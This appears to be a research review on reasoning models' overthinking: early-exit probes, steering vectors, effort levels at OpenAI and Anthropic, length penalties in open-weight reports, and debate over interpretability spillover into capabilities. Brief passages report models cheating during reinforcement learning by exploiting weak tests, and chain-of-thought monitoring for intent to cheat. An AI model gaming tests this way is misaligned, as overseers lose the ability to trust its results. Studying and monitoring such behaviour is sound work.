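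Other papers define waste differently and find similar amounts. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports that more than 60% of the reasoning was redundant in each of the eight combinations of model and benchmark it covers, though it counts only chains that ended correctly. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) finds that about 50% of tokens come after the model's answer changes for the last time.

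### Three ideal ways to spend a token budget

The share of tokens after the peak does not show which kind of method could save them. Guan and colleagues therefore calculated the token–accuracy frontier for three ideal strategies, using the correct answers to make the best possible choices at each average budget:

- routing, which gives each question either full thinking or none;
- a cap per question, which sets one token limit for all 16 chains on the same question;
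- early exit, which stops every chain at its own best point.

The table shows what percentage of the full budget each strategy needs to match the 72.3% accuracy of full thinking in these tests. Each strategy does at least as well as the one above it, because a cap can reproduce either routing choice and early exit can reproduce any cap. The token figures are those percentages of the 8,281-token average. They are approximate because the percentages are limits on the budget, and the best choices may use fewer tokens.

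| Ideal strategy | Budget needed to match full thinking | Approximate tokens per question | Highest accuracy at any budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 71.4% | 5,900 | 73% |
| Cap per question | 35.0% | 2,900 | 76% |
| Early exit for each chain | 14.2% | 1,180 | 81% |

At this accuracy, a signal read from the individual chain could save at most about 1,720 tokens per question beyond what ideal question-level budgets save. That is the difference between 2,900 and 1,180 tokens, or 21% of full thinking. Such a signal could help because the overthinking ratio differed by 20 points on average between two chains from the same model on the same question.

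Black-box signals could capture some of this saving, because trial answers and output probabilities also depend on the individual chain. If a rule based on trial answers brought the average down to 2,000 tokens, a probe could save at most 820 more. But no developer has ideal question-level budgets, and a probe could save more than 1,720 tokens over a real budget because it would also help tell hard questions from easy ones. A classifier that reads the question could do some of that too.

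The frontiers limit only methods that cut a chain short. Training and steering change what the model writes, so they can reach combinations of accuracy and token count that truncating the original chain cannot. After Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning, the 7B distilled model used 30% as many tokens as before and lost half a point of accuracy. Ideal caps in OTBench left 35% of the tokens, but that figure is an average over six models, and Zhao and colleagues used only mathematics benchmarks.

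### Why the true room is smaller

The ideal strategies benefit from luck, because they use the same 16 answers to choose the stopping point and to score it. If a model is right exactly 90% of the time at each of 20 test points on a chain, stopping early neither helps nor hurts. The chance of 16 right answers out of 16 at any one point is 0.9¹⁶, or 18.5%, and the chance that this happens at least once in 20 points is 98%. The metric would nearly always show a peak of 100% and a false loss of about 10 points.

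Guan and colleagues discarded some of the answers to test how much their number matters. With 4 answers at each point instead of 16, the share of tokens after the peak rose from 64.3% to 74.7%, and the accuracy loss rose from 9.03 to 11.07 points. Both figures were still falling as the number of answers increased from 12 to 16, so more answers would probably lower them further.

Luck probably inflates the results for early exit more than those for the caps, because each cap is scored on 256 answers (16 from each of 16 chains), while the stopping point of a single chain is scored on only 16. The gap of 1,720 tokens is therefore probably too large, by an unknown amount.

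Zhou and colleagues found much smaller possible savings with a coarser method. They forced one answer every 512 tokens on the harder MATH-500 problems and limited chains to 4,096 tokens. An ideal rule that stopped each chain at its best checkpoint saved 39% of tokens and raised accuracy by 1.8 points on the 1.5B distilled model and 2.5 points on the 7B one. In OTBench's measurements, 82.4% of the 7B model's MATH-500 tokens come after the peak. Easy problems, longer chains and more frequent tests all raise the OTBench figure, so the measurements need not conflict, but they would lead a developer to expect very different savings.

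In both studies, better stopping could add little accuracy on mathematics. Zhou and colleagues took 379 points at which the 1.5B model already had a correct answer and let it continue four times from each. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, and in 348 of the 379 cases the model kept its answer all four times. A stopping signal is therefore useful mainly for saving tokens.

### How close real methods come

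Guan and colleagues ran one published method for each strategy, and all three fell short of their frontiers. For early exit they used ThinkBrake, which compares the log probability of the closing marker with that of the most likely other token. They did not test an early-exit probe or count the computation needed to produce the signal.

*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) also tested probes, and it counted every token a method generates, including trial answers. It ran ten stopping methods on the recorded chains of five models, among them Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning effort. The reference is the smallest of several token budgets at which the model answers correctly. Each method's score is the share of the accuracy gap between no thinking and the reference that it closes, multiplied by the ratio of the reference's token count to the method's.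 A method that closes 80% of the gap with twice the reference's tokens scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

The table gives accuracy on the mathematics and science benchmarks, with this score in brackets.

| Method | Signal | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best budget in hindsight | Correct answers | 89.4% | 89.1% |
| Full thinking | None | 82.4% | 82.1% |
| DEER | Output probabilities | 77.3% (0.381) | 74.0% (0.193) |
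| EntroCut | Output probabilities | 77.3% (0.380) | 74.1% (0.207) |
| PUMA | Trial answers and the text | 79.9% (0.278) | 78.4% (0.165) |
| Thought Calibration | Activations | 66.1% (0.216) | 51.9% (0.042) |
| TERMINATOR | Activations | 45.0% (0.089) | 63.3% (0.077) |

Neither activation-based method came close to DEER or EntroCut on these models. The comparison may be unfair to the activation-based methods, because Nguyen and colleagues trained both on mathematics problems, while the tests include science questions. TERMINATOR also scored about the same as no thinking on two of the other models, which suggests its classifier was badly fitted. Activations did better on programming, where Thought Calibration had the highest score of any method on Google's Gemma 4 E4B, although it was less accurate than DEER there.

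The hindsight reference in this study also benefits from luck. It raised one 8-billion-parameter model's score from 54.0% to 73.0% on tests of factual accuracy, many of them yes-or-no questions. Because the reference tries several budgets and keeps any that gives the right answer, part of this gain may come from lucky guesses, which no stopping signal could reproduce.

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, used a more practical reference, a single token cap for every question, and compared it with a small classifier that reads trial answers, their probabilities and the words in the reasoning. Each method was allowed to turn a right answer into a wrong one on at most 5% of questions. Across 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the cap saved 20.5% of tokens and the classifier 22.7%. The classifier saved 10 to 17 percentage points more than the cap on mathematics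 with Qwen3 models, but 4 to 14 points less on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU.

The cap does well on MMLU-Pro because the models get 18% to 41% of those questions wrong even with full thinking. Cutting short the reasoning chains on those questions loses no right answers, and a cap shortens all the long ones without identifying them first.

Dong and colleagues also trained a probe on Qwen3-8B's activations to predict whether stopping was safe. The table shows the share of tokens saved under the same 5% limit.

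| Qwen3-8B | Single cap | Classifier on trial answers | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 13.7% | 25.2% | 14.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 31.1% | 26.0% | 18.9% |

The probe added almost nothing to a single cap on MATH-500 and did worse on MMLU-Pro. The probe was weak, with an AUC of 0.69 on MATH-500 and 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, and Dong and colleagues say a stronger one may do better.

A probe's signal should take less compute than trial answers, a difference OTBench leaves out. For each trial answer, the server must reprocess the question and the reasoning so far unless it has stored the earlier computation. When Dong and colleagues priced each reprocessed token at a quarter of an output token, the trial-answer classifier saved nothing on either benchmark. The probe still saved 9.5% on MATH-500, compared with 7.1% for the cap.

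That price is realistic for customers who use a model through a company's interface, but they cannot read activations and so cannot use a probe. Developers who run their own servers can, but the probe has less of an advantage there because the classifier adds little time. With storage switched off, the classifier raised the time per generated token by at most 4% over full thinking.

### Whether the room shrinks as developers train for brevity

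The overthinking ratio varies widely between models. In OTBench, 41.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's thinking tokens came after the peak, compared with 74.4% of Qwen3-30B's. GPT-OSS-20B also wrote half as much, 4,963 tokens on average against 10,031. Multiplying these figures gives a rough split of each model's thinking:

| Model | Tokens up to the peak | Tokens after the peak | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | about 2,900 | about 2,000 | 76.6% |
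| Qwen3-30B | about 2,600 | about 7,500 | 83.0% |

By this estimate, the two models need similar amounts of thinking to reach their peak, and nearly all the difference in length comes afterwards. If OpenAI's training removed those later tokens, a stopping signal has much less left to save on GPT-OSS-20B. But the models come from different companies, differ in accuracy, and ran with different sampling settings, so training for brevity is only one possible explanation. Size does not seem to be the reason, since the three distilled models range from 7 to 32 billion parameters and all fall between 64.8% and 68.6%.

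Experiments with length penalties suggest that the easy savings run out. According to *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026), longer answers are less often correct at the start of training, so penalizing length also favors accuracy. This relation weakens as training continues, and penalizing length further starts to remove reasoning the model needs.

A model can also learn a stopping signal through training, as in *Step-GRPO*. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that this works for the stopping rule of PUMA, the method it introduced. PUMA itself saved 26.2% of tokens across five models while preserving accuracy.

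Training for ability adds new waste. *Ring-Zero* (2026), on reinforcement learning for models of up to a trillion parameters, reports that answers keep getting longer unless something controls their length, even on simple questions that the model solved on its first attempt. Wan and colleagues saw the same on a much smaller model. Each new round of training for ability could therefore bring back some of the waste that the last round of training for brevity removed.

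Dong and colleagues compared the 7B version of AdaptThink with stopping rules applied to the distilled model it was trained from. On MATH-500, AdaptThink saved 56.3% of the distilled model's tokens, and the best stopping rule saved 24.9%. On MMLU-Pro, AdaptThink saved 19.6% and the best rule saved 28.5%. Training may leave more savings for a stopping signal to find in some subjects than in others. They did not apply a stopping rule to AdaptThink itself, which would have measured the remaining savings.

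None of these studies measured the remaining saving on one model before and after training it for brevity, so the idea that such training shrinks it is untested. OTBench's procedure would suit the test. The gap between ideal caps and ideal early exit is the relevant figure, since that is what a per-chain signal can add. If the 7B distilled model still had a gap of 21% after Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning had cut its answers to 2,454 tokens, a perfect signal could save about 510 tokens per question. In practice, a probe would save some part of that, and so would a rule based on output probabilities.

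## What developers say they use in deployed models

The measurements so far come from open models that researchers can run and edit. For commercial models, the evidence is mostly what the companies publish. OpenAI and Anthropic describe their methods briefly in announcements and documentation, while developers of open-weight models often publish technical reports that include the training rewards.

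### OpenAI's adaptive reasoning

In November 2025 OpenAI released GPT‑5.1, an upgrade to GPT‑5 that adjusts how long it thinks to the difficulty of the request. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025) says of the method only that "we overhauled the way we trained it to think". The post's example is a request for the command that lists globally installed packages in npm, a tool for installing JavaScript software. At medium effort, GPT‑5 took about 250 tokens and 10 seconds, and GPT‑5.1 took about 50 tokens and 2 seconds. GPT‑5.1's visible answer was longer, with an introductory sentence and two commands instead of one. If the counts cover the whole response, GPT‑5.1 did almost no thinking on this request.

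A company picks the examples in its own launch post, so this one is weak evidence of the average saving. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025), the announcement for ChatGPT users, reports that on a representative mix of ChatGPT tasks, GPT‑5.1 Thinking was roughly twice as fast as GPT‑5 Thinking on the fastest tasks and twice as slow on the slowest. OpenAI therefore moved thinking from easy requests to hard ones, and total thinking time may have gone up. For example, if one request had taken 4 seconds and another 60, they would now take 2 and 120 seconds, and the average would rise from 32 to 61.

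At high effort, GPT‑5.1 scored higher than GPT‑5 on five of the nine benchmarks in the post for developers, tied on one and scored lower on three. It scored 76.3% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, against GPT‑5's 72.8%, and 94.0% on AIME 2025 against 94.6%. Its largest drop, from 81.1% to 77.9%, was on Tau2-bench Retail, a test of customer-service agents. Benchmarks like these consist mostly of hard tasks, on which GPT‑5.1 thinks longer, so the scores do not measure whether shorter thinking on easy requests reduces accuracy.

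A better stopping signal could save the most tokens on those long, hard requests. In the open models that Guan and colleagues measured, 57% of thinking tokens on competition problems came after accuracy had peaked. It is unknown whether the same is true of GPT‑5.1.

OpenAI attributes the change to training, so a probe or steering vector used at run time is probably not the main cause. The training could still have used a reward that somebody designed after studying activations, which would count as interpretability-derived under the convention in the first section.

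OpenAI also saves tokens by letting models answer without reasoning first. GPT‑5.1 has a "none" setting for reasoning effort, which is the default for developers, and in ChatGPT a router matches each query to a model. Later models have kept the effort setting. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested it on three versions of GPT‑5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and four open-weight models, all of which offer several effort levels.

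### Anthropic's move from token budgets to effort levels

According to Anthropic's documentation, customers used to set a thinking budget, the maximum number of thinking tokens for each request, but now choose an effort level from "low" to "max". Anthropic's *Effort* calls this level "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Anthropic phased out the budget over four versions of Opus, its largest widely available model at the time.

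| Model | What happens to a fixed thinking budget |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | It works, alongside the effort level |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | It works, but Anthropic advises against it and plans to remove it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic no longer supports it |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The request returns an error |

The replacement is adaptive thinking, where the effort level controls how readily the model thinks. At "low" the model skips thinking on simple tasks, and at "high", the default, it almost always thinks. The only remaining hard limit covers thinking and the answer together, and it cuts the response off even if the answer is unfinished.

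Anthropic's *Steering thinking* states that the effort level "is rendered into the prompt", so it reaches the model as text. Anthropic's servers can store the computation for a prompt and reuse it when the next request begins with the same text. In the page's demonstration, a second request at the same effort reused 3,546 stored tokens. When a third request changed the effort from "high" to "medium", the server had to process all 3,546 again. A steering vector applied to the whole prompt would also have made the stored computation useless, so the evidence that effort is set through text is the page's statement, not the demonstration. The "steering" in the title means effort levels and written instructions, not edits to activations.

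Lydia Hallie, who works on Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, writes in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) that training taught the model how to behave at each effort level. Anthropic's documentation supports this indirectly by stating that Opus 4.7 follows the levels more strictly than Opus 4.6 did, particularly "low" and "medium".

Hallie adds that the team pays close attention to overthinking during training because it makes the model less effective. The post does not explain how the team detects it. Token counts and transcripts would be enough, but the team could also use a probe, and Hallie's statement is consistent with either method.

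The documentation gives no reason for dropping fixed budgets, but an experiment with Claude Opus 5 suggests one. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) tested the model on writing and revising robot programs with a budget of either 32,000 or 4,000 thinking tokens per request. Median thinking for a first program was 17,800 tokens with the large budget and 18,600 with the small one. The model worked in many short turns, with a median of about 400 thinking tokens each, so neither budget limited its thinking. The setting may not have reached the model at all, since Anthropic's documentation no longer offers a budget for recent models. Even if it did, a cap on each request would do little to limit an agent that spreads its thinking over dozens of turns.

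Showing that steering helps a deployed model requires comparing it with the model's effort level. In the direct comparisons two sections ago, a short written request for brevity beat most steering vectors on newer models, even though those models had no special training on the wording. An effort level is a written request that the developer has trained the model to follow, so it should be harder to beat.

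### Training recipes in open-weight reports

Among the published recipes, DeepSeek's is for the largest model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a version with 1.6 trillion parameters, about 49 billion of which are active for each token. The model has three modes: no thinking, "Think High" and "Think Max". DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for the modes, each with its own length penalty and limit on total length, and used on-policy distillation instead of a final round of mixed reinforcement learning. "Think Max" also adds an instruction to the prompt to use maximum effort.

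The later DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has a finer control for reasoning effort. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reproduces the model's prompt format, in which a line at the top gives the effort as a number from 1 to 100. Customers can change that number, which produces the 2.5-fold range in output tokens described in the first section.

Reflection, a company that trains open-weight models, gives more detail in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam has 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token. During reinforcement learning, each attempt at a task came with an effort value that set its token budget. An attempt that ran out of budget ended there and received no correctness reward. A linear length penalty favoured the shorter of two equally correct attempts. When a judge model found cheating in an attempt, such as exploiting a weak test, the attempt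 lost its correctness reward but the length penalty still applied.

After reinforcement learning, Beam solved more software tasks at similar output lengths and reached similar scores with fewer tokens. It also learned to use larger budgets. On the software benchmark DeepSWE at an effort value of 512, its score rose from 35% when training was 79% complete to 41% at the end. Reflection added harder tasks during training and reports only the overall effect of reinforcement learning, so the length penalty's contribution is unknown.

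Boss Zhipin, a Chinese recruitment company, describes a more elaborate reward in *Nanbeige 4.2-3B* (2026). The model has 3 billion parameters, not counting the table that turns tokens into numbers. Each problem has its own token budget b, the median length of the correct answers that earlier versions of the model gave to it. An answer of length L that goes over the budget gets

r = task reward − α·p·(L − b)/(Lmax − b)

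Here Lmax is the longest answer allowed, α is the largest possible penalty, and p is the share of the current attempts at the problem that are fully correct. In an invented example, α is 0.5, the budget is 4,000 tokens, the maximum is 20,000 and the answer is 12,000 tokens long, halfway between the budget and the maximum. If the model solves the problem 90% of the time, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. If it solves the problem 10% of the time, the penalty is 0.025. The penalty therefore pushes the model strongly toward short answers on problems it usually solves and very little on problems it usually fails. The developers also alternate periods with and without the penalty so that the model keeps trying longer approaches.

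Much of the reduction in Nanbeige's output length came before this stage, from training that did not target length. The developers first ran two rounds of reinforcement learning with a reward model that scored each response's overall quality and penalized repetition and failure to stop. The table gives average output tokens before and after those two rounds, with accuracy in brackets.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
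|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 19,545 (50.0%) | 7,915 (57.0%) |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 25,905 (65.5%) | 15,182 (72.1%) |
| PinchBench (tasks for an agent) | 20,515 (55.9%) | 11,808 (75.5%) |

Token use fell by 41% to 60% while accuracy rose. Part of the drop comes from responses that used to run to the length limit, since the share with format errors or excessive length fell from 17% to 2% on AA-LCR and from 6.5% to zero on LiveCodeBench. The developers also report much less circular reflection in the model's thinking, even though the second round of training used mostly answers without thinking. Steering vectors such as SEAL's are meant to reduce the same habit, but here a general reward for good answers reduced it.

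Other developers adapt published rewards. *MiniCPM-o 4.5* (2026), on an open model for real-time interaction through sound and images, describes a length reward taken from Kimi k1.5, an earlier model from Moonshot. The reward compares answers to the same question. If three correct answers are 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens long, and the differences are large enough to count in full, they receive +0.5, 0 and −0.5. A wrong answer can lose reward for being long but cannot gain any for being short. The developers left the reward out for the first 480 training steps so that the model would improve faster. *Athena-Brain Technical Report* (2026), on a model for controlling robots, describes a reward for reaching correct answers with fewer tokens, and a budget of 16,000 tokens.

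Including Naver, which used L1's rewards, six developers describe using a length-based reward for models they released or built into products. These models range from 3 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. Most controlled experiments on such rewards used small models. The reports show that developers also consider the rewards worth using on much larger ones, but none of the results above compares the same model trained with and without such a reward.

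None of these accounts of how developers control thinking length, open or closed, mentions a probe, a steering vector or a finding about activations.

### What trained effort control leaves unsaved

Sun and colleagues' results suggest that effort settings leave enough unnecessary thinking in deployed models that a probe could still help. Among tasks that a model solved at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On Terminal-Bench, where an agent carries out tasks by typing commands, going from low to extra-high effort multiplied the average cost by 2.5 for GPT‑5.6 Sol and by 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5.

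Hallie writes that Claude generally does not use more tokens on simple tasks just because effort is high. A threefold increase on tasks that low effort already solves seems to conflict with that, although those tasks aren't necessarily simple. Sun and colleagues conclude that effort acts more like a fixed multiplier on computation than like a budget the model adjusts to each task.

Their figures probably overstate the waste. Each agent task ran only once at each effort level, so some of the low-effort successes were lucky. The ideal stopping points in the previous section have the same bias.

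A probe that shortens chains of thought could recover only part of the waste. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests agents on changes to real software projects, GPT‑5.6 Sol's average cost per task rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra-high effort. Input tokens accounted for $0.43 of the $0.97 increase, because the agent made 28.4 calls to the model instead of 14.7 and each call reread the growing history. Saving that money requires detecting that the whole task is finished, while the early-exit probes described earlier only detect that one answer is ready.

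Turning thinking off does not reliably help either. GPT‑5.6 Luna, another version of the model, made 21.5 calls per task with no thinking, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much as it did at low effort.

Sun and colleagues tested a simple remedy that uses no activations. Their method starts every task at the lowest effort and raises the effort only after a check finds the result wrong. It matched or beat always using the highest effort on every model and benchmark, and cost less for most of the closed models. The method needs a reliable check, which many everyday requests lack. Without one, somebody has to choose the effort in advance, and Sun and colleagues found that models can't reliably do this from the task description.

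Reading activations might help with that choice. Sheng and colleagues' probe predicts, before the thinking begins, how long it will be. That probe is a possible starting point, but predicting whether low effort will succeed would be more useful.

### How much the silence counts

A developer who uses a probe to save thinking tokens may not say so. How much its silence tells an outsider depends on how likely the developer would have been to mention the method. Suppose that p is the probability that a developer uses such a method, judged before reading its publications, and m is the chance that it would mention the method if it used one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of use after finding no mention is

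p(1 − m) / (p(1 − m) + 1 − p)

The numbers in the table are invented, and p is 20% in every row.

| Developer and method | Chance of a mention if used (m) | Probability of use after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Closed developer, any method | 5% | 19% |
| Open-weight developer, method used in training | 80% | 5% |
| Open-weight developer, method added to its own serving software | 30% | 15% |

For the closed developer, the probability is (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8), or about 0.19. Its silence barely changes the initial probability of 0.2, because it would probably have been silent in either case. For the open-weight developer with a training method, the probability is (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8), or about 0.05, so silence cuts it to a quarter of what it was.

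OpenAI and Anthropic belong in the first row. A single sentence about overhauled training leaves room for almost any method.

Nanbeige belongs in the second row because its developers describe each stage of training, including the formula for the length penalty, and name no probe or steering method. Reflection and DeepSeek are less clear-cut. Their descriptions of effort control include length penalties, budgets and prompts, so they probably didn't also use an activation-based reward in that stage. But a passage about training could easily omit a stopping probe, because the probe would be part of the software that runs the model for customers.

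The open-weight reports are also not independent of one another. MiniCPM's developers adapted Moonshot's reward, and Reflection follows DeepSeek's published method for keeping token sampling consistent between generation and training. If developers mostly build on each other's methods, all five reports could omit activation-based methods because of one early choice that the others inherited. The omissions would then be much weaker evidence that these methods don't work than if five teams had each tried them and given up.

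Developers' statements about effort levels are also evidence. A company that has trained its model to act on an effort level has less waste left for a probe to remove, and so less reason to build one. This lowers p for closed developers too, by an amount that depends on how much the savings from effort training and from probes overlap. The missing experiment described earlier would measure that overlap.

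### Why use may be rare, and how it could stay hidden

The strongest practical reason to expect developers to make little use of interpretability is that a length penalty requires almost no extra work or compute. Beam's reinforcement learning ran for four weeks on 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips and produced more than 100 million attempts at tasks. Adding a length term to the reward takes no further runs, and shorter attempts reduce the compute the run needs. A probe or steering vector is a separate project with its own data and tests.

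Developers also have to repeat this work for every new version of a model, because activations change with training. Anthropic's effort page covers four successive versions of Opus. Customers send the same word, "low" or "high", to all of them, and each version's training determines how it responds.

Steering may work differently in large models such as Beam and DeepSeek-V4, which divide many of their layers into groups of parameters called experts. Each token passes through only a few experts, chosen according to its activations. Reflection found that even small numerical differences can change which experts process a token, and took care to reproduce the same choices in training as in generation. A steering vector changes activations by much more than a rounding error, so it may send tokens to different experts. Vitenko's direction still saved tokens on a large Qwen3 model that uses experts,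 but results from the small distilled models, which have no experts, may not carry over.

Serving software is another obstacle to steering. DeepSeek stores the computation for earlier text on disk so later requests with the same opening can reuse it. Steering changes that computation, so requests steered with different strengths could not share it. Changing Anthropic's effort level has the same drawback, but steering would also need new code at the layer where the edit happens. An effort line in the prompt works with any software that can run the model, which matters to an open-weight developer whose customers do their own serving.

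The obstacle is smaller for a stopping signal that fits into software that developers already use. Beam comes with a 1.9-billion-parameter component for speculative decoding, and SpecExit places its signal in this kind of component.

Developers who want to know what a model is thinking can often read its chain of thought. Reflection checked Beam's chains of thought for signs that the model intended to cheat, but did not train directly against what it found. A text monitor keeps working when the model's activations change, although it depends on the model writing its reasoning openly.

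Developers could still use interpretability in deployed models without customers noticing. Customers of closed models can't inspect the activations, and they often can't see the full reasoning either. Anthropic bills for all thinking tokens but shows customers only a summary of the thinking, or nothing. Sun and colleagues make a similar complaint about effort settings, that buyers see the result but can't judge whether the reasoning they paid for was necessary. If a provider used a probe to end some chains of thought early, customers would see lower bills and perhaps slightly different answers, but they couldn't tell whether the probe or training had caused the change.

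An interpretability method that developers use only during training would be the hardest to detect, even in an open-weight model. A developer could steer a teacher model towards brevity and train a student on its output, or use a probe to find the passages that a length penalty should target. The released model would produce brief reasoning, but its weights would contain no probe or steering vector. Outsiders could trace the saving to the method only through the developer's own account or by comparing models trained with and without it.

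## Whether reasoning interpretability spills over into capabilities more than other interpretability

Outsiders cannot count methods that leave no trace in a released model, so the debate over whether interpretability strengthens AI models relies on published research and on judgements about what would have happened without interpretability. Some people who work on AI safety fear that interpretability causes a lot of capability spillover, because a developer who understands a model better can also improve it faster. Research on reasoning looks like the clearest case of this spillover.

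Researchers who study reasoning measure how many tokens a model writes and how often it is right. Developers who want a model that is cheaper to run or more capable try to improve the same two measures, so they can apply a finding directly. Zhang and colleagues and Sheng and colleagues each went from a finding to a token saving within one paper. A probe for deception can help a developer detect when a model is lying, but it doesn't make the model cheaper or more accurate.

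Companies that could use these methods are already involved in the research, as Together AI is through CREST, and the OTBench measurements suggest that models do plenty of unnecessary reasoning. If interpretability removes it, developers can use the freed compute for longer thinking on hard problems or for further training.

However, a finding about reasoning can be quick to apply without adding a gain that developers couldn't have achieved otherwise. Developers can measure token counts and correct answers without looking inside the model, so they can train on them directly. This makes findings about reasoning easy to apply, but it also means developers can easily do without them. The comparisons in earlier sections fit this pattern, since DEER came close to Zhang and colleagues' probe, and a prompt for brevity came close to Hou and colleagues' projection on Qwen3-14B.

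Converting token savings into accuracy gives a rough estimate of the size of the spillover. On DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, using 2.5 times as many output tokens raised benchmark accuracy by 9.2 points, or about 7 points per doubling. A method that saves 24% of tokens at equal accuracy lets a developer run 1/0.76 = 1.32 times as much thinking at the same cost, which is 0.4 of a doubling, or about 2.8 points. A 5% saving, roughly SEAL's margin over a word penalty on the two distilled models, is worth about 0.5 points. These estimates assume that every doubling adds the same number of points and that the method saves the same share of tokens at higher effort. They suggest that the spillover is noticeable if no black-box method exists and small if one does.

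### The dispute about interpretability in general

Much of the public argument took place on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two sites where many AI safety researchers post. Nate Soares (2023), in *Request stop advancing AI capabilities*, asked people who deliberately push the frontier of AI to stop. He suggested they instead figure out how modern AI systems work, preferably in a network of people who promise not to use their insights to advance the frontier before they understand what they are building.

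One commenter replied that the two activities do not separate cleanly, because successful interpretability tools will be debugging tools. The commenter argued that engineers in fields such as computer graphics already depend on such tools, while developers often build neural networks without them, so a tool that showed developers a model's internal computations could speed up progress dramatically.

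Another commenter asked for one example of a major advance that interpretability had decisively influenced, and wrote that the field's record shows "pretty much zero capabilities externalities". The commenter wanted to settle the matter by measuring a method's effect on both a safety metric, such as how well it detects trojans (hidden behaviours that an attacker has planted in a model), and general metrics, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks.

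Dan H, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum. He counts progress that mainly improves a safety goal as evidence that a research area favours safety, and progress that also improves something "highly indicative of general capabilities" as evidence against this. By this test, he judges that interpretability has favoured safety, because it has not affected general capabilities so far. He prefers experiments to common sense here because results in deep learning are often hard to explain even in hindsight.

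For research on reasoning, the result of this test depends on which general metric a researcher picks. An early-exit probe shows spillover on the token–accuracy frontier, which it improves, but not on accuracy with unlimited thinking, which it leaves unchanged. The frontier is the better metric for reasoning models because a developer can use the saved tokens to raise accuracy. To find the counterfactual gain, a researcher has to measure the improvement over the best black-box frontier.

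Lawrence Chan, who had co-written a post on whether to publish interpretability research, wrote in a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* that researchers had credited interpretability for capability advances before, but that as far as he knew none of those advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models. He cited the "Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton's observation that general methods that use more computation tend to beat methods with hand-designed structure. A steering vector for one behavior of one model is hand-designed structure of this kind, while a length penalty works at any scale of training.

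Chan cautions that few capability advances of any origin last, so each failure provides little information, and that a single success could have a very large effect. If one in five advances credited to interpretability lasted on average, ten in a row would still fail to last about 11% of the time. The record therefore makes frequent large spillovers unlikely but doesn't exclude an occasional one.

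Other participants reply that the search for citations misses the most likely kind of influence. Interpretability may change how engineers picture a neural network, which would not show up in citations. Their usual example is Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic whose illustrated explanations appear in many machine-learning courses. Sceptics answer that teachers choose these explanations because they are clear and interesting, and that engineers learn more from debugging and working with hardware and software libraries. Neither side has offered data. If this influence is real, most of it probably comes from general explanations of how networks represent things, which Olah was publishing years before reasoning models existed.

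### Calls for restraint

The dispute bears on what researchers should study and publish. The post that Chan commented on argues that capability spillover is a strong reason to keep most good interpretability research unpublished, and suggests learning from how military researchers share results without making them public. It also acknowledges that secrecy does serious harm, since publishing drives scientific progress, and leaves the question open. *The risk reward tradeoff of interpretability research* suggests choosing safer topics, or safer areas within interpretability, and otherwise working cautiously. One commenter on the case study disagreed with limiting publication, arguing that barriers to sharing would harm a young academic field more than spillover would.

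NicholasKross (2023), in *Why and When Interpretability Work is Dangerous*, offers rules of thumb for judging individual projects. A project is dangerous if it gives a clearer picture of an AI's thinking without a reliable way to change it, or if it makes powerful models easier or more efficient to train. It is less dangerous if people use it to steer a model's behaviour. These rules conflict for research on reasoning. A vector that shortens chains of thought is less dangerous because it steers behaviour, but more dangerous because shorter chains make reinforcement learning more efficient. NicholasKross also concedes that developers seem to ignore much interpretability work or find little use for it.

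Leaving early-exit experiments out of interpretability papers would do little to limit the spillover into capabilities. Anyone who reads that a probe can find a model's answer halfway through its chain of thought can think of stopping there. To prevent that, researchers would have to withhold the finding itself, which is the part with value for safety. Other teams have also already published black-box methods that save similar numbers of tokens.

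### Hungry Hungry Hippos and Hyena

The standard example of spillover concerns how models handle long texts. Most language models use attention, in which each token gathers information from all the tokens before it, so a text ten times longer needs about 100 times as much computation. State space models instead keep a running summary of the text. Their computation grows roughly as N log N, where N is the text's length, so 10,000 tokens need about 13 times as much computation as 1,000. Earlier state space models were worse than attention at language.

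In December 2022, "Hungry Hungry Hippos" proposed H3, a state space model meant to close that gap. The paper drew on Anthropic's research earlier that year on induction heads, which are parts of an attention model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. If "Mr Dursley" appears in a text and "Mr" appears again later, an induction head raises the predicted probability of "Dursley".

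The H3 team used a related test called associative recall, in which a model might see the pairs a–2, b–7 and c–4, then b again, and have to answer 7. In a passage the case study quotes, the H3 team writes that the construction in Anthropic's paper inspired their sketch of a two-layer attention model that solves this test. The team then designed its own layer to recall earlier tokens and compare tokens across the text, as the test requires.

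The Hyena paper, which describes a later architecture that builds on H3, acknowledges "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers" (the usual attention-based models) and cites the induction-heads paper among three works. Both teams therefore borrowed an explanation of what attention can do, but no interpretability tools such as probes or steering vectors. The explanation gave the H3 team something to test and a target for its design.

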